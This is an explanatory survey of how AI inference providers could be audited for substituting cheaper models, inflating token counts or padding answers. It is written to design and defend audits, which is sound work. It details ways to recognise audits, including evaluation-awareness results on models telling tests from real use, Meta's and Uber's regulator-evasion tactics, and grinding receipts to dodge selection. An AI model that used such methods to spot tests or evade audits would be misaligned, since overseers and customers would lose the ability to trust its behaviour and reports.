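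It also matters which customers bear the loss. If the unaudited 1% consists of all requests in a language the auditor doesn't use, the provider can give everyone who writes in that language a cheaper model while its overall record still looks excellent.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

Meta's response to scam advertisements in Japan shows how this can work. According to a Reuters investigation by Jeff Horwitz, published on December 31, 2025 and reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Japanese regulators were upset in 2024 by the large number of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue.

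Anyone can search Meta's database of its advertisements, the Ad Library, by keyword. The company realised that the regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, staff then identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most often to find scams. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

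Within a few months, a memo reported that staff had found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the previous week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a Japanese outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan didn't impose the verification rule. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. It also built lists of keywords that regulators in each country might try.

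Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. The company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the search results, so users did see fewer scams. Stone said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Meta had also stepped up its ordinary enforcement in Japan, so the searches may not be why the government held back.

Still, Meta's method closely matches the calculation above. Meta didn't need to know which searches came from regulators, because it treated every popular search as a possible inspection and cleaned up the results. Advertisements that none of these searches returned were in the region where a is close to zero, so the regulators' checks gave Meta little reason to look for them. A stricter threat from Japan could have made Meta clean up the same search results more thoroughly without affecting anything else. The memo's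 count covers only what staff found in their own searches, so it can't show how many scams remained elsewhere.

Godinot and colleagues cite the episode as an example of an audit that fails because the company can see the auditor's queries. Meta had an easier task than an AI provider would, because the regulators used a tool that few ordinary users have any reason to open, whereas an auditor of an AI provider can use the same API as everyone else.

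### How well can AI models recognise tests?

Safety researchers have the best evidence on recognising AI tests. They worry that a model may behave better when it appears to be under test, so they measure how well models can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A provider could use the same ability to screen its traffic for audits.

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

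In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found scores of up to 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and up to 0.95 on those in which the model used tools to carry out tasks.

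These models read the whole transcript, including the answers. A provider that substitutes a model to save money has to decide before there is an answer, although one that inflates a token count can wait. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) comes closer to the substituting provider's position because it uses only the prompt. The researchers measured the internal activity of six open-weight models as each finished reading a prompt, and tried to separate real chats from three standard sets of test questions. Every model had at least one layer that separated them with an AUROC above 0.7. The models almost never mentioned a test in their answers, even on prompts from a test of honesty, where at least 93.9% of answers showed no sign of awareness. An auditor therefore can't assume its request went unnoticed just because the answer doesn't mention a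 test.

The most useful figures come from OpenAI, which could compare tests with its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It flagged as tests 98.9% to 100% of conversations from six groups of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it flagged came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

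The team then took real conversations, removed the last answer and had GPT-5.2 write a new one. The detector flagged 5.12% of these, about the same as for real traffic. Under the penalty formula, if an auditor used conventional tests and the provider recognised 98.9% of them, the penalty on unflagged requests would have to rise about 85-fold. With replayed conversations, it would hardly change. That result holds only for this detector, though. A provider could also check its records for the original conversation, which the GPT-5.2 detector didn't do.

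### From test scores to penalties

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on both the AUROC and how cautious the provider chooses to be. Suppose, for example, that the scores of audits and of ordinary requests follow bell curves of the same width, and that the provider cheats only on the half of ordinary traffic that looks least like an audit. The table shows how many audits fall in the same score range and the minimum increase in the penalty needed to deter this cheating.

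| AUROC | Share of audits in the least suspicious half | Increase in penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 16% | 3-fold |
| 0.83 | 9% | 6-fold |
| 0.89 | 4% | 12-fold |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50-fold |

Real scores needn't follow bell curves, and those of Li and colleagues can't follow one exactly because each score averages a handful of yes-or-no answers. But a detector that seems mediocre at catching tests can still be useful to a provider that settles for cheating half its customers.

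*CertClaim* comes closest to measuring the problem directly, because it tests whether a provider could recognise requests designed for audits. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier based on short runs of characters recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from synthetic coding tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of other requests. Recognition at that rate would raise the penalty needed to deter lying about 250-fold. The classifier costs almost nothing to run, whereas having a frontier model read every request could easily cost more than the fifth of a cent that the provider earns from a lie.

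For another set of audits in the paper, the classifier caught only 1.1%, which is no better than chance. Its AUROC stayed between 0.518 and 0.536 even after it had seen 300 leaked examples. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a gap in coverage. If the auditor never sends one kind of request that makes up 7% of ordinary traffic, but matches the rest of that traffic perfectly, the best possible classifier has an AUROC of only about 0.535. So even when the AUROC is this low, there may be a sizeable group of requests on which the provider can cheat without risk.

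### What the measurements miss

None of these studies measured how well a provider can detect hidden audits among its own customers' requests. In some ways they probably make detection look easier than it would be, because safety tests often need unusual situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test. An auditor who wants to know which model answered, or how many tokens it used, can often ask about something ordinary instead.

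Audits lose this advantage if they depend on special questions. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) says that questions designed to reveal a model's identity are hard to fool but recognisable. Public question sets are even easier to recognise because, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, a provider can look up each request in the list.

In other ways, the measurements may underestimate how well a provider can detect audits. Li and colleagues prompted general-purpose models without training them for the task, whereas a provider could train a detector on its actual traffic and improve it whenever it discovered an audit. A provider also sees more than one conversation at a time. Cai and colleagues suggest that a provider might substitute less often when a customer repeats the same prompts, since repetition is a sign of testing.

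*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines a closely related problem, in which a provider looks for people who spread their requests over many accounts to copy its model. A classifier separated prompts written by a language model from real users' prompts with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, so an auditor who asks an AI model to invent realistic customer requests could be easy to spot. An auditor who uses real prompts could still be spotted if the account as a whole looks artificial. In one of the paper's comparisons, accounts of randomly chosen real prompts were distinguished from genuine accounts with an AUROC of 0.88. These accounts returned to the same topics less than real users tend to.

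A more basic difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know u(s). Only the provider sees all of its traffic, so only it can calculate a/u for each kind of request. The auditor has to rely on public substitutes. The best known is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that researchers gathered from volunteers between April 2023 and May 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared WildChat with OpenAI's private data. Using WildChat, they could estimate how often various kinds of misbehaviour occur in real use to within a factor of about three on average.

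Predicting rates of misbehaviour is good enough for many safety studies, but it is a much easier standard than going unnoticed. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Predictions were much worse for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, which WildChat mostly lacks. An auditor that drew all its requests from WildChat would almost never check a long coding session, so a provider could run those sessions on a cheaper model with very little risk of being caught.

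## How can audits be made indistinguishable from ordinary use?

An auditor can pose as a customer, hide the questions it will score among many it won't, or select real customers' requests after the provider has answered them. Only the last method gives the provider no clue about which requests will be audited, but it also requires the most from the provider.

| Design | What the provider sees before it reports | Main cost | Main weakness |
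|---|---|---|---|
| Covert customer | A request that should look like any other | Realistic prompts and accounts | Clues that link the auditor's accounts |
| Selection after delivery | A real customer's request | Keeping evidence about every request | Customers' privacy |
| Hidden audit set | A long list of questions, openly sent for an audit | Answering questions that nobody checks | The provider can treat the whole list specially |

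### Posing as a customer

The auditor opens an account, pays the normal price, sends a request and keeps the answer and the report. It can then compare the answer with those of a genuine copy of the model, or identify itself and demand evidence. Guo and colleagues use the second method. In their scheme, the provider returns a commitment with every answer, which is a short code that prevents the provider from changing its internal records later. The auditor identifies itself as soon as the answer arrives, and the provider must then prove that those records match the advertised model.

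The provider has to send its commitment with the answer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) criticises an earlier scheme in which the provider computes its evidence only on request. Under that scheme, the provider could answer with a cheap model and run the advertised one only when the auditor asks for evidence.

Consumer authorities use the term "mystery shopping" for checks in which an inspector poses as an ordinary customer. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to companies that train image classifiers for clients. The authority orders a model as a client would, then compares it with its own clean and deliberately corrupted models to see whether the company has added hidden behaviour. The law determines whether an authority may use a cover identity,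 and the practical difficulty is making that identity convincing.

Uber's Greyball program shows how a company can spot inspectors who pose as customers. According to the New York Times report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Uber Uses Ubiquitous Surveillance to Identify and Block Regulators* (2017), Uber drew a digital boundary around city offices and watched for people who kept opening and closing the app there. It also checked whether a user's credit card belonged to an institution such as a police credit union, so a card could identify an inspector even if the ride request was ordinary. Officials running large stings sometimes bought dozens of phones to create separate accounts. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber showed the people it identified a fake version of the app with "ghost cars", until its chief security officer banned the use of Greyball against local regulators in March 2017.

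AI providers already have tools for detecting coordinated accounts, built for a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. Anthropic identified the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some accounts to individual researchers. The same methods could expose an auditor that pays for thirty accounts with one card.

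Timing alone can reveal that an auditor's accounts are connected. The method in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when requests arrive and answers finish. When one program spreads its requests over many accounts, the accounts tend to take turns being busy, whereas unrelated customers' accounts don't. Given a fifth of the accounts in a group, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several common ways of distributing requests. It can't tell an auditor from a company with several accounts, but a dishonest provider can answer every such group honestly. The auditor's accounts therefore have to run independently of one another, as unrelated customers' accounts do.

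This makes it risky for the auditor to reveal itself after each answer, because each revealed account helps the provider find the others. At 3,000 audits a day and ten per account, the auditor would also need 300 new accounts daily. A safer variant, which Guo and colleagues don't discuss, is to reveal a whole batch of accounts shortly before the provider is allowed to delete its records. The delay doesn't weaken the evidence, because the commitments already fix it.

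Account age can help a provider identify audits. If every audit comes from an account less than a month old, and such accounts send 5% of ordinary requests, the provider can cheat on the other 95% without risk, however natural the prompts are. The auditor has to keep some accounts for years or recruit established customers.

Zhu and colleagues take their prompts from real conversations in WildChat and send each one only once. An older test they compare with theirs sends ten prompts ten times each, a pattern that a provider could notice. Their test needs 100 requests, and the auditor makes up for the lack of repetition by running its own copy of the model 100 times per prompt. They didn't try it against a provider that knows the method. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* also uses real prompts, drawn at random from conversations on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where people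 compare models. Both collections are public, so a provider could learn to recognize the prompts, which is a good reason for the requirement in *KBF* that test questions be easy to replace.

Chen and colleagues need even fewer requests. Their test for padding sends each of 20 ordinary questions twice, once unchanged and once with an added harmless sentence asking for the reasoning in clear steps. Forty requests are normal for one account, but twenty pairs of nearly identical questions might look unusual.

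Auditing requires little extra computation. Guo and colleagues found that recording the evidence slowed an honest provider by at most about 1%. Proving one answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, so 3,000 proofs would take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. That would add less than 0.3% to the time needed to produce a billion answers. The auditor spends most of its own effort making audits look like ordinary use.

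Some customers are very hard to imitate, such as a hospital with a negotiated contract or a software company whose coding sessions run for hours. But covert buying exposes no real customer's data, and it needs no cooperation from the provider if the auditor only compares answers. It may be the only workable way to audit unofficial resellers, which are unlikely to cooperate.

### Choosing requests after delivery

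The auditor doesn't have to imitate customers if it can check their actual requests. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose this for a peer-to-peer network in which people with idle graphics cards answer AI requests for money. The owner of the card, called a worker, is the provider here. A gateway passes on the jobs, and each one goes through four steps:

1. The gateway signs a description of the job, including the model, the settings, the price and a digest of the prompt. The description also names the future public random number that will decide whether to audit the job.
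2. The worker answers, and it and the gateway both sign a receipt that records a digest of the answer, the usage and the amount due.
3. The receipt goes into a public log that allows additions but no changes.
4. After the deadline for logging, a public source publishes the random number, and anyone can work out which receipts it selects.

A digest is the output of a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that looks random and changes completely if the data changes at all. Let H be a hash function with values from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, R the receipt, ρ the random number, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. Leaving out a fixed label, the auditor checks the receipt if

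H(H(R) ‖ ρ) / 2²⁵⁶ < p.

The left side is effectively a random number between 0 and 1. If p is 0.001, a receipt with a value of 0.00042 is audited and one with a value of 0.731 isn't. On average, the rule selects one receipt in a thousand. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't exempt a friend or target a rival without being noticed.

When the worker answers, ρ doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows which requests it will select and the worker has no audit to spot. In the terms used earlier, a(s) equals u(s) for every feature s, including the customer's payment card, the account's age and the time of day. Lin and Zhang set a higher p for workers with less to lose, but they publish the rate, and nothing in a request changes it.

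The random number has to come from outside, because if the receipt alone determined the selection, the worker could calculate the result in advance and alter trivial details until the receipt was not selected. At an audit rate of one in a thousand, this would take 1.001 attempts on average. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured such an attack on a related system, which checks randomly chosen parts of the computation behind an answer. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small early model.

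They conclude that the provider must fix exactly one record per request before the random number appears. A provider that could register several records, or choose which random number to use, would pick a combination that hid its lie. Lin and Zhang prevent the provider from choosing the number by specifying in advance which one will be used. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a protocol for checking companies that fine-tune models for clients, instead uses the first number that drand, a public randomness service, publishes after the provider has sealed its record. The tested version generated its random numbers locally, so the timing of the public numbers has not been tested in that protocol.

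A provider can also refuse to hand over evidence once it sees that one of its false reports has been selected. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for refusing to whoever runs the service, but the deterrence condition implies that it must be at least F. Otherwise, the provider will refuse and face only the smaller penalty.

The selection rule covers only what is in the log. A provider can avoid an audit by leaving out a receipt, or pass one by logging a good answer and delivering a worse one. Customers' software can catch both by checking that each receipt is in the log and that its digest matches the answer received. But customers have little reason to check when the victim is the tax office. An auditor could instead make a few covert purchases and check only that each one appears in the log. Even an accurate log doesn't show which model ran, so someone still has to rerun or otherwise test the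 selected requests. *TensorCommitments* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own method, where a commitment fixes the record but doesn't establish that the claimed model produced it.

Because any request might be selected for audit, the provider has to keep evidence about all of them. Guo and colleagues estimate about 1 kilobyte per token for their kind of evidence, so a billion 1,000-token answers would take up about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). With 25 hidden reasoning tokens for each visible one, as with o3, the total is 26 petabytes. But if the random number used to select requests is released an hour after delivery, the provider can then delete the bulky technical records of every unselected request. At a billion requests a day, it would hold about one petabyte at any time, even with the reasoning included.

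Privacy is harder to deal with, because an auditor normally has to read what a real customer wrote in order to rerun the request. Lin and Zhang's public log contains no prompts or answers, but the service keeps the original input under restricted access until the result can no longer be challenged, then deletes it. Users are told about this. If 3,000 of every billion requests are audited, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance that an auditor will read one of them. Many people would accept that, but a hospital or a law firm might not be allowed to.

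If sensitive requests were exempt from audits, the provider could lie without risk on any request it recognized as exempt. Lin and Zhang avoid this by never sending sensitive jobs to outside workers, but a commercial provider that serves hospitals can't do the same. Auditors could work inside the provider's own secure systems, or the provider could prove that its computation was correct without revealing the prompt. In Lim and Yong's prototype, however, the verifier sees both the prompt and the answer.

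Lin and Zhang calculate that about 0.3 audit reruns per worker per day are enough to deter cheating, however many jobs the worker handles, assuming that an audit detects 90% of cheating and that auditors don't collude with workers. The rate can be this low because a worker caught lying loses up to a week's unpaid earnings, and it doesn't need to rise with workload because a busier worker has more to lose. In their working example, a network called BeeNet, the operator still runs the audits itself, so the paper doesn't test the public selection rule in practice.

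### Hiding the questions that count

Godinot and colleagues start with an audit that the provider knows about. A regulator wants to find out whether a model, such as one that approves loans, favours one group over another. The regulator sends the model n questions and compares the two groups' approval rates. The provider fails if the difference exceeds a set tolerance.

A provider that knows which questions belong to the audit can pass by changing very few answers. Each changed answer in the smaller group moves that group's approval rate by one divided by the group's size. If 400 questions are split evenly between two groups, each group has 200, so hiding a disparity that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers.

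To catch this, the regulator can plant questions with known answers, called canaries. The detection formula given earlier was 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. With m = 2 altered answers, k = 50 canaries and q = 1 (the provider recognises none of them), it gives

1 − (1 − 2/400)^50 ≈ 22%.

If the provider recognises half the canaries, q is 0.5 and the chance of success falls to about 12%. Adding canaries is a poor remedy because, even if the provider recognised none of them, the regulator would need to know roughly 310 of the 400 answers beforehand to have a 95% chance, and a regulator that already knew that many would have little need for the audit.

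Godinot and colleagues' protocol, R²esPIR, keeps the provider from learning which questions count. It uses private information retrieval (PIR), a cryptographic way to fetch one entry from a database without revealing which. Suppose the database holds the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the regulator wants the third. The regulator sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with each number encrypted so that all four look random. The encryption allows arithmetic on the hidden numbers, so the provider can multiply each answer by the matching encrypted number and add the results. The total is an encrypted 1, the third answer, which only the regulator can decrypt. The provider has used every entry in the same way and can't tell which one the regulator retrieved.

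In R²esPIR, the provider and regulator agree on a large set of N candidate questions. The provider answers them all and sends the regulator a digest of the full table of answers, which stops it from changing them later. The regulator then picks n questions at random, retrieves those answers through PIR and calculates the disparity. The regulator learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider worried about its model being copied.

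The main theorem gives a number of altered answers that is enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability. Let x be the disparity above the tolerance, r the risk of failing that the provider accepts, and n_min and N_min the size of the smaller group in the audit set and in the candidate set. The number is

m = (x + √(2 ln(4/r) / n_min)) × N_min,

rounded up. The factor N_min appears because the provider must now alter answers throughout the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin, which the provider needs because a random sample may look less fair than the set it came from.

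Detection depends on the share of answers altered, so a larger candidate set doesn't by itself make the provider easier to catch. If the 400 questions come from a balanced set of 2,000, the provider can bring the disparity down to the tolerance by changing ten answers. That is the same 0.5% as before, so 50 canaries still catch the provider only 22% of the time. However, the provider is no longer certain to pass, and does so only about half the time. Detection improves only if it alters more answers to raise those odds. The theorem also shows only that altering m answers is enough, not that the provider has to alter that many.

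The experiments are simulations on three public data sets, covering credit-card defaults, criminal risk scores and hate speech. In each of seven comparisons, the provider hides half its disparity and wants an 80% chance of passing. Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 20% to 36% for gender in the credit data and from 68% to 90% for race in the criminal risk scores. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidate set, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

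The doubling depends on the provider being cautious. The published group sizes imply that the safety margin exceeds the regulator's tolerance in all seven comparisons. The provider therefore can't get that far below the threshold, so in the experiments it erases its disparity completely. The margin is also generous. For race in the criminal risk scores, a bell-curve estimate (not in the paper) suggests that about 94 altered answers, rather than the paper's 156, would already give the provider its 80% chance. Detection with 50 canaries would then be around 75%, only a little better than the 68% without hiding.

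The cryptography adds little overhead. After preparation, each retrieval took about a millisecond with a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds with an 8-gigabyte table. For a language model, producing the extra answers would probably take more computation than retrieving them.

R²esPIR hides which answers the auditor reads, but the provider still knows that an audit is under way. Like an announced inspection, it therefore can't show which model serves ordinary customers. Suppose an auditor requests answers to 100,000 prompts and secretly reads 3,000 of them, and the provider saves a fifth of a cent per request by substituting a cheaper model. The provider can use the advertised model for all 100,000 prompts, at an extra cost of $200, and still save $2 million by cheating on a billion other requests.

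The protocol therefore has to be tied to the service customers receive. Godinot and colleagues mention the option of getting the canaries' answers from the provider's public API. If the answers on the list differ from those a paying customer gets, the provider is treating the audit differently. But the auditor has to buy those answers without being recognised, so it again needs convincing accounts, payment and timing.

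Another way is to use a sealed log of real requests, and the answers customers received, as the candidate set. But the provider can't change those answers, so concealing which ones the auditor reads adds little to the deterrent.

Godinot and colleagues also consider having the provider run its model on encrypted questions it can't read, which would remove the need for a shared list. Running a model this way is still slow and often requires changing the model. It would also work only if many ordinary customers encrypted their questions in the same way, since otherwise the provider could tell from the encryption which questions were audits.

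## How reliably can an audit expose a false report?

Hiding an audit stops a cheating provider from behaving honestly only when audited, but the auditor still has to work out whether the provider lied. The detection probability d is the chance that the auditor catches a lie, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that it accuses an honest provider. For a given test, both depend on the lie, on the auditor's settings and on how an honest version of the same service would behave.

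### Where the errors come from

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A cheaper model can also give the same answer as the expensive one. If both would reply "Paris", the answer doesn't show which one ran. An auditor that sees only text therefore has to pool many answers, and its verdict applies to the service as a whole. To judge a single report, it needs evidence about the computation behind the answer.

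When an audit checks which model answered, d rises with the difference between the claimed model and the one used, the number of answers, and the share of requests on which the provider cheats. The false-alarm rate depends mostly on how closely the auditor's reference copy of the model matches an honest version of the service.

For token counts, d depends on how much of the text the auditor can see. The auditor can recount visible text, which gives some evidence, but d is zero for hidden reasoning unless the auditor has another source of evidence.

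The auditor also chooses a threshold for raising an alarm, and a looser threshold raises both d and f. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off for their own method on the model Qwen3-32B. Loosening the thresholds raised the detection of 8-bit copies about twelvefold, from 0.44% to 5.1% of requests, but raised the estimated false-alarm rate 3,000-fold, from 2 in 100 million to 6 in 100,000.

### Ranking answers against a reference model

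The test by Zhu and colleagues needs only the text of the service's answers, but it is limited to models with public weights. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor compares one answer from the service with 100 from the auditor's own copy of the model. The auditor cuts every answer off after 30 tokens and scores how unlikely its wording is under the copy. To compute the score, the auditor finds each token's rank among the copy's likely next tokens (first, second, fiftieth), takes the logarithm of each rank and averages the results.

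If the service's answer scores higher than 63 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.63. When the service runs the same model that produced the reference answers, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks for the 100 prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. When it runs a different model, the ranks tend to cluster. The auditor raises an alarm if an honest service would produce ranks at least as uneven as those observed less than 5% of the time, so f is 5% for each audit of 100 requests.

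Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that cheated on anything from none to all of their requests, and averaged the chance of an alarm over that range. A test that couldn't tell the models apart would score about 0.05, from false alarms alone. The score was 0.049 for 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, so the test couldn't detect them. It was 0.13 for an 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B and between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of the three models. The score also depended on the questions, and for the 4-bit Gemma it fell from 0.39 to 0.14 on coding tasks.

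The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the reference closely matches the honest service. Moving the same Llama model to a different graphics card raised the alarm rate to 9.4%. Chen and colleagues later tried the test on honest services that put the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" before every request. The average false-alarm rate over four models rose from 5% to 37%. The rate reached 97% for Ministral-3-14B but barely changed for Qwen3-14B. A provider that adds such an instruction hasn't lied about its model, so an auditor needs to know the provider's default instructions before treating an alarm as evidence of substitution.

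Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor that tests an honest provider once a month has a 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### Betting against a token count

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* avoids that problem with a test for false counts of visible text. The paper's example is the answer "Tangier, Morocco", which a model might write as four tokens. A provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens instead of one and charge for six. The customer sees the same text either way, and the longer split is valid, so no single report can prove that the provider lied. Chen and colleagues found that re-splitting text this way could raise the reported count by 30% to 50%.

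The auditor compares each reported count with the average number of tokens that the model would use for that text. To estimate this average, the auditor makes the model write the same text several times, blocking any token that doesn't match it, and gives more weight to the ways of splitting the text into tokens that the model was more likely to produce. The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token, so the model must be open or the provider must give the auditor access.

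Let E be the reported count minus the estimate. The auditor places a series of imaginary bets that the provider is over-reporting. It starts with $1 and, after each answer, multiplies its money by

1 + λE,

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the provider is honest, E averages zero, so on average the auditor neither gains nor loses. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. As long as the bets are small enough that the auditor can't lose more than it has, the chance that its money ever reaches $20 is at most one in twenty. The auditor raises an alarm when the money passes $20, which keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5% for the whole audit, however long it runs.

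In the experiments, λ was 0.07 for a small Llama model. If the provider adds two tokens to every answer, the money grows by 14% each time and passes $20 after 23 answers, ignoring random variation. With one extra token, this takes 45 answers. The audits caught every simulated cheat within about 70 answers. Honest providers went through 150 audits for each of three models, with up to 100 answers per audit, and there were no false alarms.

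Those models were small, with between one and eight billion parameters, and no real provider took part. The test also detects over-reporting on average, not on a particular bill. If the provider inflates its counts very slightly, random variation in E can outweigh the growth, and an auditor that keeps λ fixed may never reach $20. But the auditor can apply the test to bills that customers saved months earlier, so a provider can't escape by reporting honestly once it hears of an investigation.

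### Probing for padded answers

A correct count doesn't protect customers from padding. In their September 2026 audit of 15 services, Chen and colleagues tested for padding by measuring how much longer an answer got when the customer asked for more detail. A model already following a hidden instruction to elaborate has less room to expand. In their experiments on four open models, each of five padding methods made answers more than ten times as long when used alone, but adding a second method usually lengthened them by much less than that method would have on its own.

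The auditor scores each of the 20 questions by comparing the answers with and without the request for clear steps. A question scores 0 if the request makes the answer at least 60% longer, 1 if it makes the answer longer by less than that, and 2 if the answer gets no longer. For example, if the plain answer is 100 tokens long, a 250-token answer to the request scores 0 and a 140-token answer scores 1. The auditor adds the three highest scores and raises an alarm if the total is 3 or more. Using only the highest scores keeps normal answers from diluting the evidence when a provider pads some of its traffic. A single odd answer can't set off the alarm because each question scores at most 2.

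The test detected padding in 85.1% of simulated audits, averaged over the four models, the five methods and every share of padded requests from none to all. With 50 questions instead of 20, it detected padding in 94.4%. It wrongly flagged honest services in 0.02% of audits without a default instruction and in 1.8% with the "helpful assistant" instruction, although the latter rate was 7.3% for one model. Both versions of a question pass through the same default instructions, so most of the instructions' effect cancels out. These rates apply to a whole audit of a service, so none of them can be used as d in the condition for deterring a single false report.

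At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 15 honest services would set off 0.3 alarms on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the seven alarms in the commercial audit. It is harder to rule out that the newer GPT models respond less to a request for clear steps, which would make the test flag honest resellers of those models. Six of the eight services that offered GPT-5.4 or its mini version set off the alarm, while all four that offered GPT-4o mini scored 0. Six of the seven alarms were also at exactly the threshold, which Chen and colleagues had set using small open models. Running the test on OpenAI's own service would help to show whether the alarms came from false reports or from how the newer models respond.

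### Checking the computation

IMMACULATE, the February 2026 framework by Guo and colleagues, tests individual requests. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a commitment to its model, a digest that ties the provider to one set of weights. Each answer comes with a separate commitment to the records of how the model chose its words. Because the auditor demands proofs only for its own requests, the scheme uses no more than about 1% of an honest provider's capacity.

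Rerunning the request and comparing the two texts wouldn't work, because they can differ even when the provider did nothing wrong. Graphics cards add numbers in varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences. Occasionally, one of these differences changes which token is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

Guo and colleagues solve this by making the rerun follow the original answer. The reference model, running at full precision, processes the request and calculates its scores, called logits, for every possible first token. The rerun then uses the first token from the provider's answer, even if the reference model scored another token higher, and moves on to the second token, and so on to the end. At each step, the proof compares the provider's recorded logits with those of the reference model, for instance by turning both into probabilities and taking the total variation distance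 between them. Together, these distances form the logit distance distribution. The proof also establishes that the recorded logits lead to the tokens in the answer and that the reported count matches the number of steps.

Rounding rarely produces a large distance. With Llama 3 70B running honestly at 16-bit precision, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. An 8-bit copy exceeded it at 1.7% of steps, and the much smaller 8B version at 11%. A 1,000-token answer would average about 0.2, 17 and 110 such steps, respectively. The number varies widely between answers, however, and the auditor must set its threshold high enough that nearly all honest answers pass. It therefore catches only 1.3% to 10.3% of the answers from 8-bit copies, depending on the model and the type of question. For complete substitution, the range is 42% to 99%.

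The published commitment needs separate checking, because a provider could commit to a cheaper model from the start and then honestly prove that it ran that one. An auditor can calculate the digest of an open-weight model's public weights itself, but for a closed model, somebody has to establish that the committed weights belong to the advertised model.

The evidence on token counts is also thinner than the evidence on models. Guo and colleagues prove that reporting extra tokens is equivalent to running a different model with dummy steps added, so they didn't test over-reporting separately. If this equivalence holds in practice, IMMACULATE has a major advantage over text-based tests, because its proof covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer.

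### How many alarms should condemn a provider?

In the sampling example from Guo and colleagues, where a provider falsifies 10% of its answers and an audit exposes 1% of those, each audit has a 0.001 chance of raising an alarm. A 95% chance of at least one alarm therefore takes

N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.

audits, or about 3,000.

This treats a single alarm as conclusive, which is reasonable only if false alarms never happen. Guo and colleagues estimate that the false-alarm rate f is below 1 in 100,000 requests. At that rate, an honest provider facing 3,000 audits a day would set off a false alarm on about 3% of days, or eleven times a year. Their working rule is therefore to judge a provider dishonest only if it sets off at least four alarms in a day. An honest provider would do so on less than one day in ten million. The cheating provider in the example averages three alarms a day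 and reaches four on about 35% of days, so detecting it with 95% probability now takes a week.

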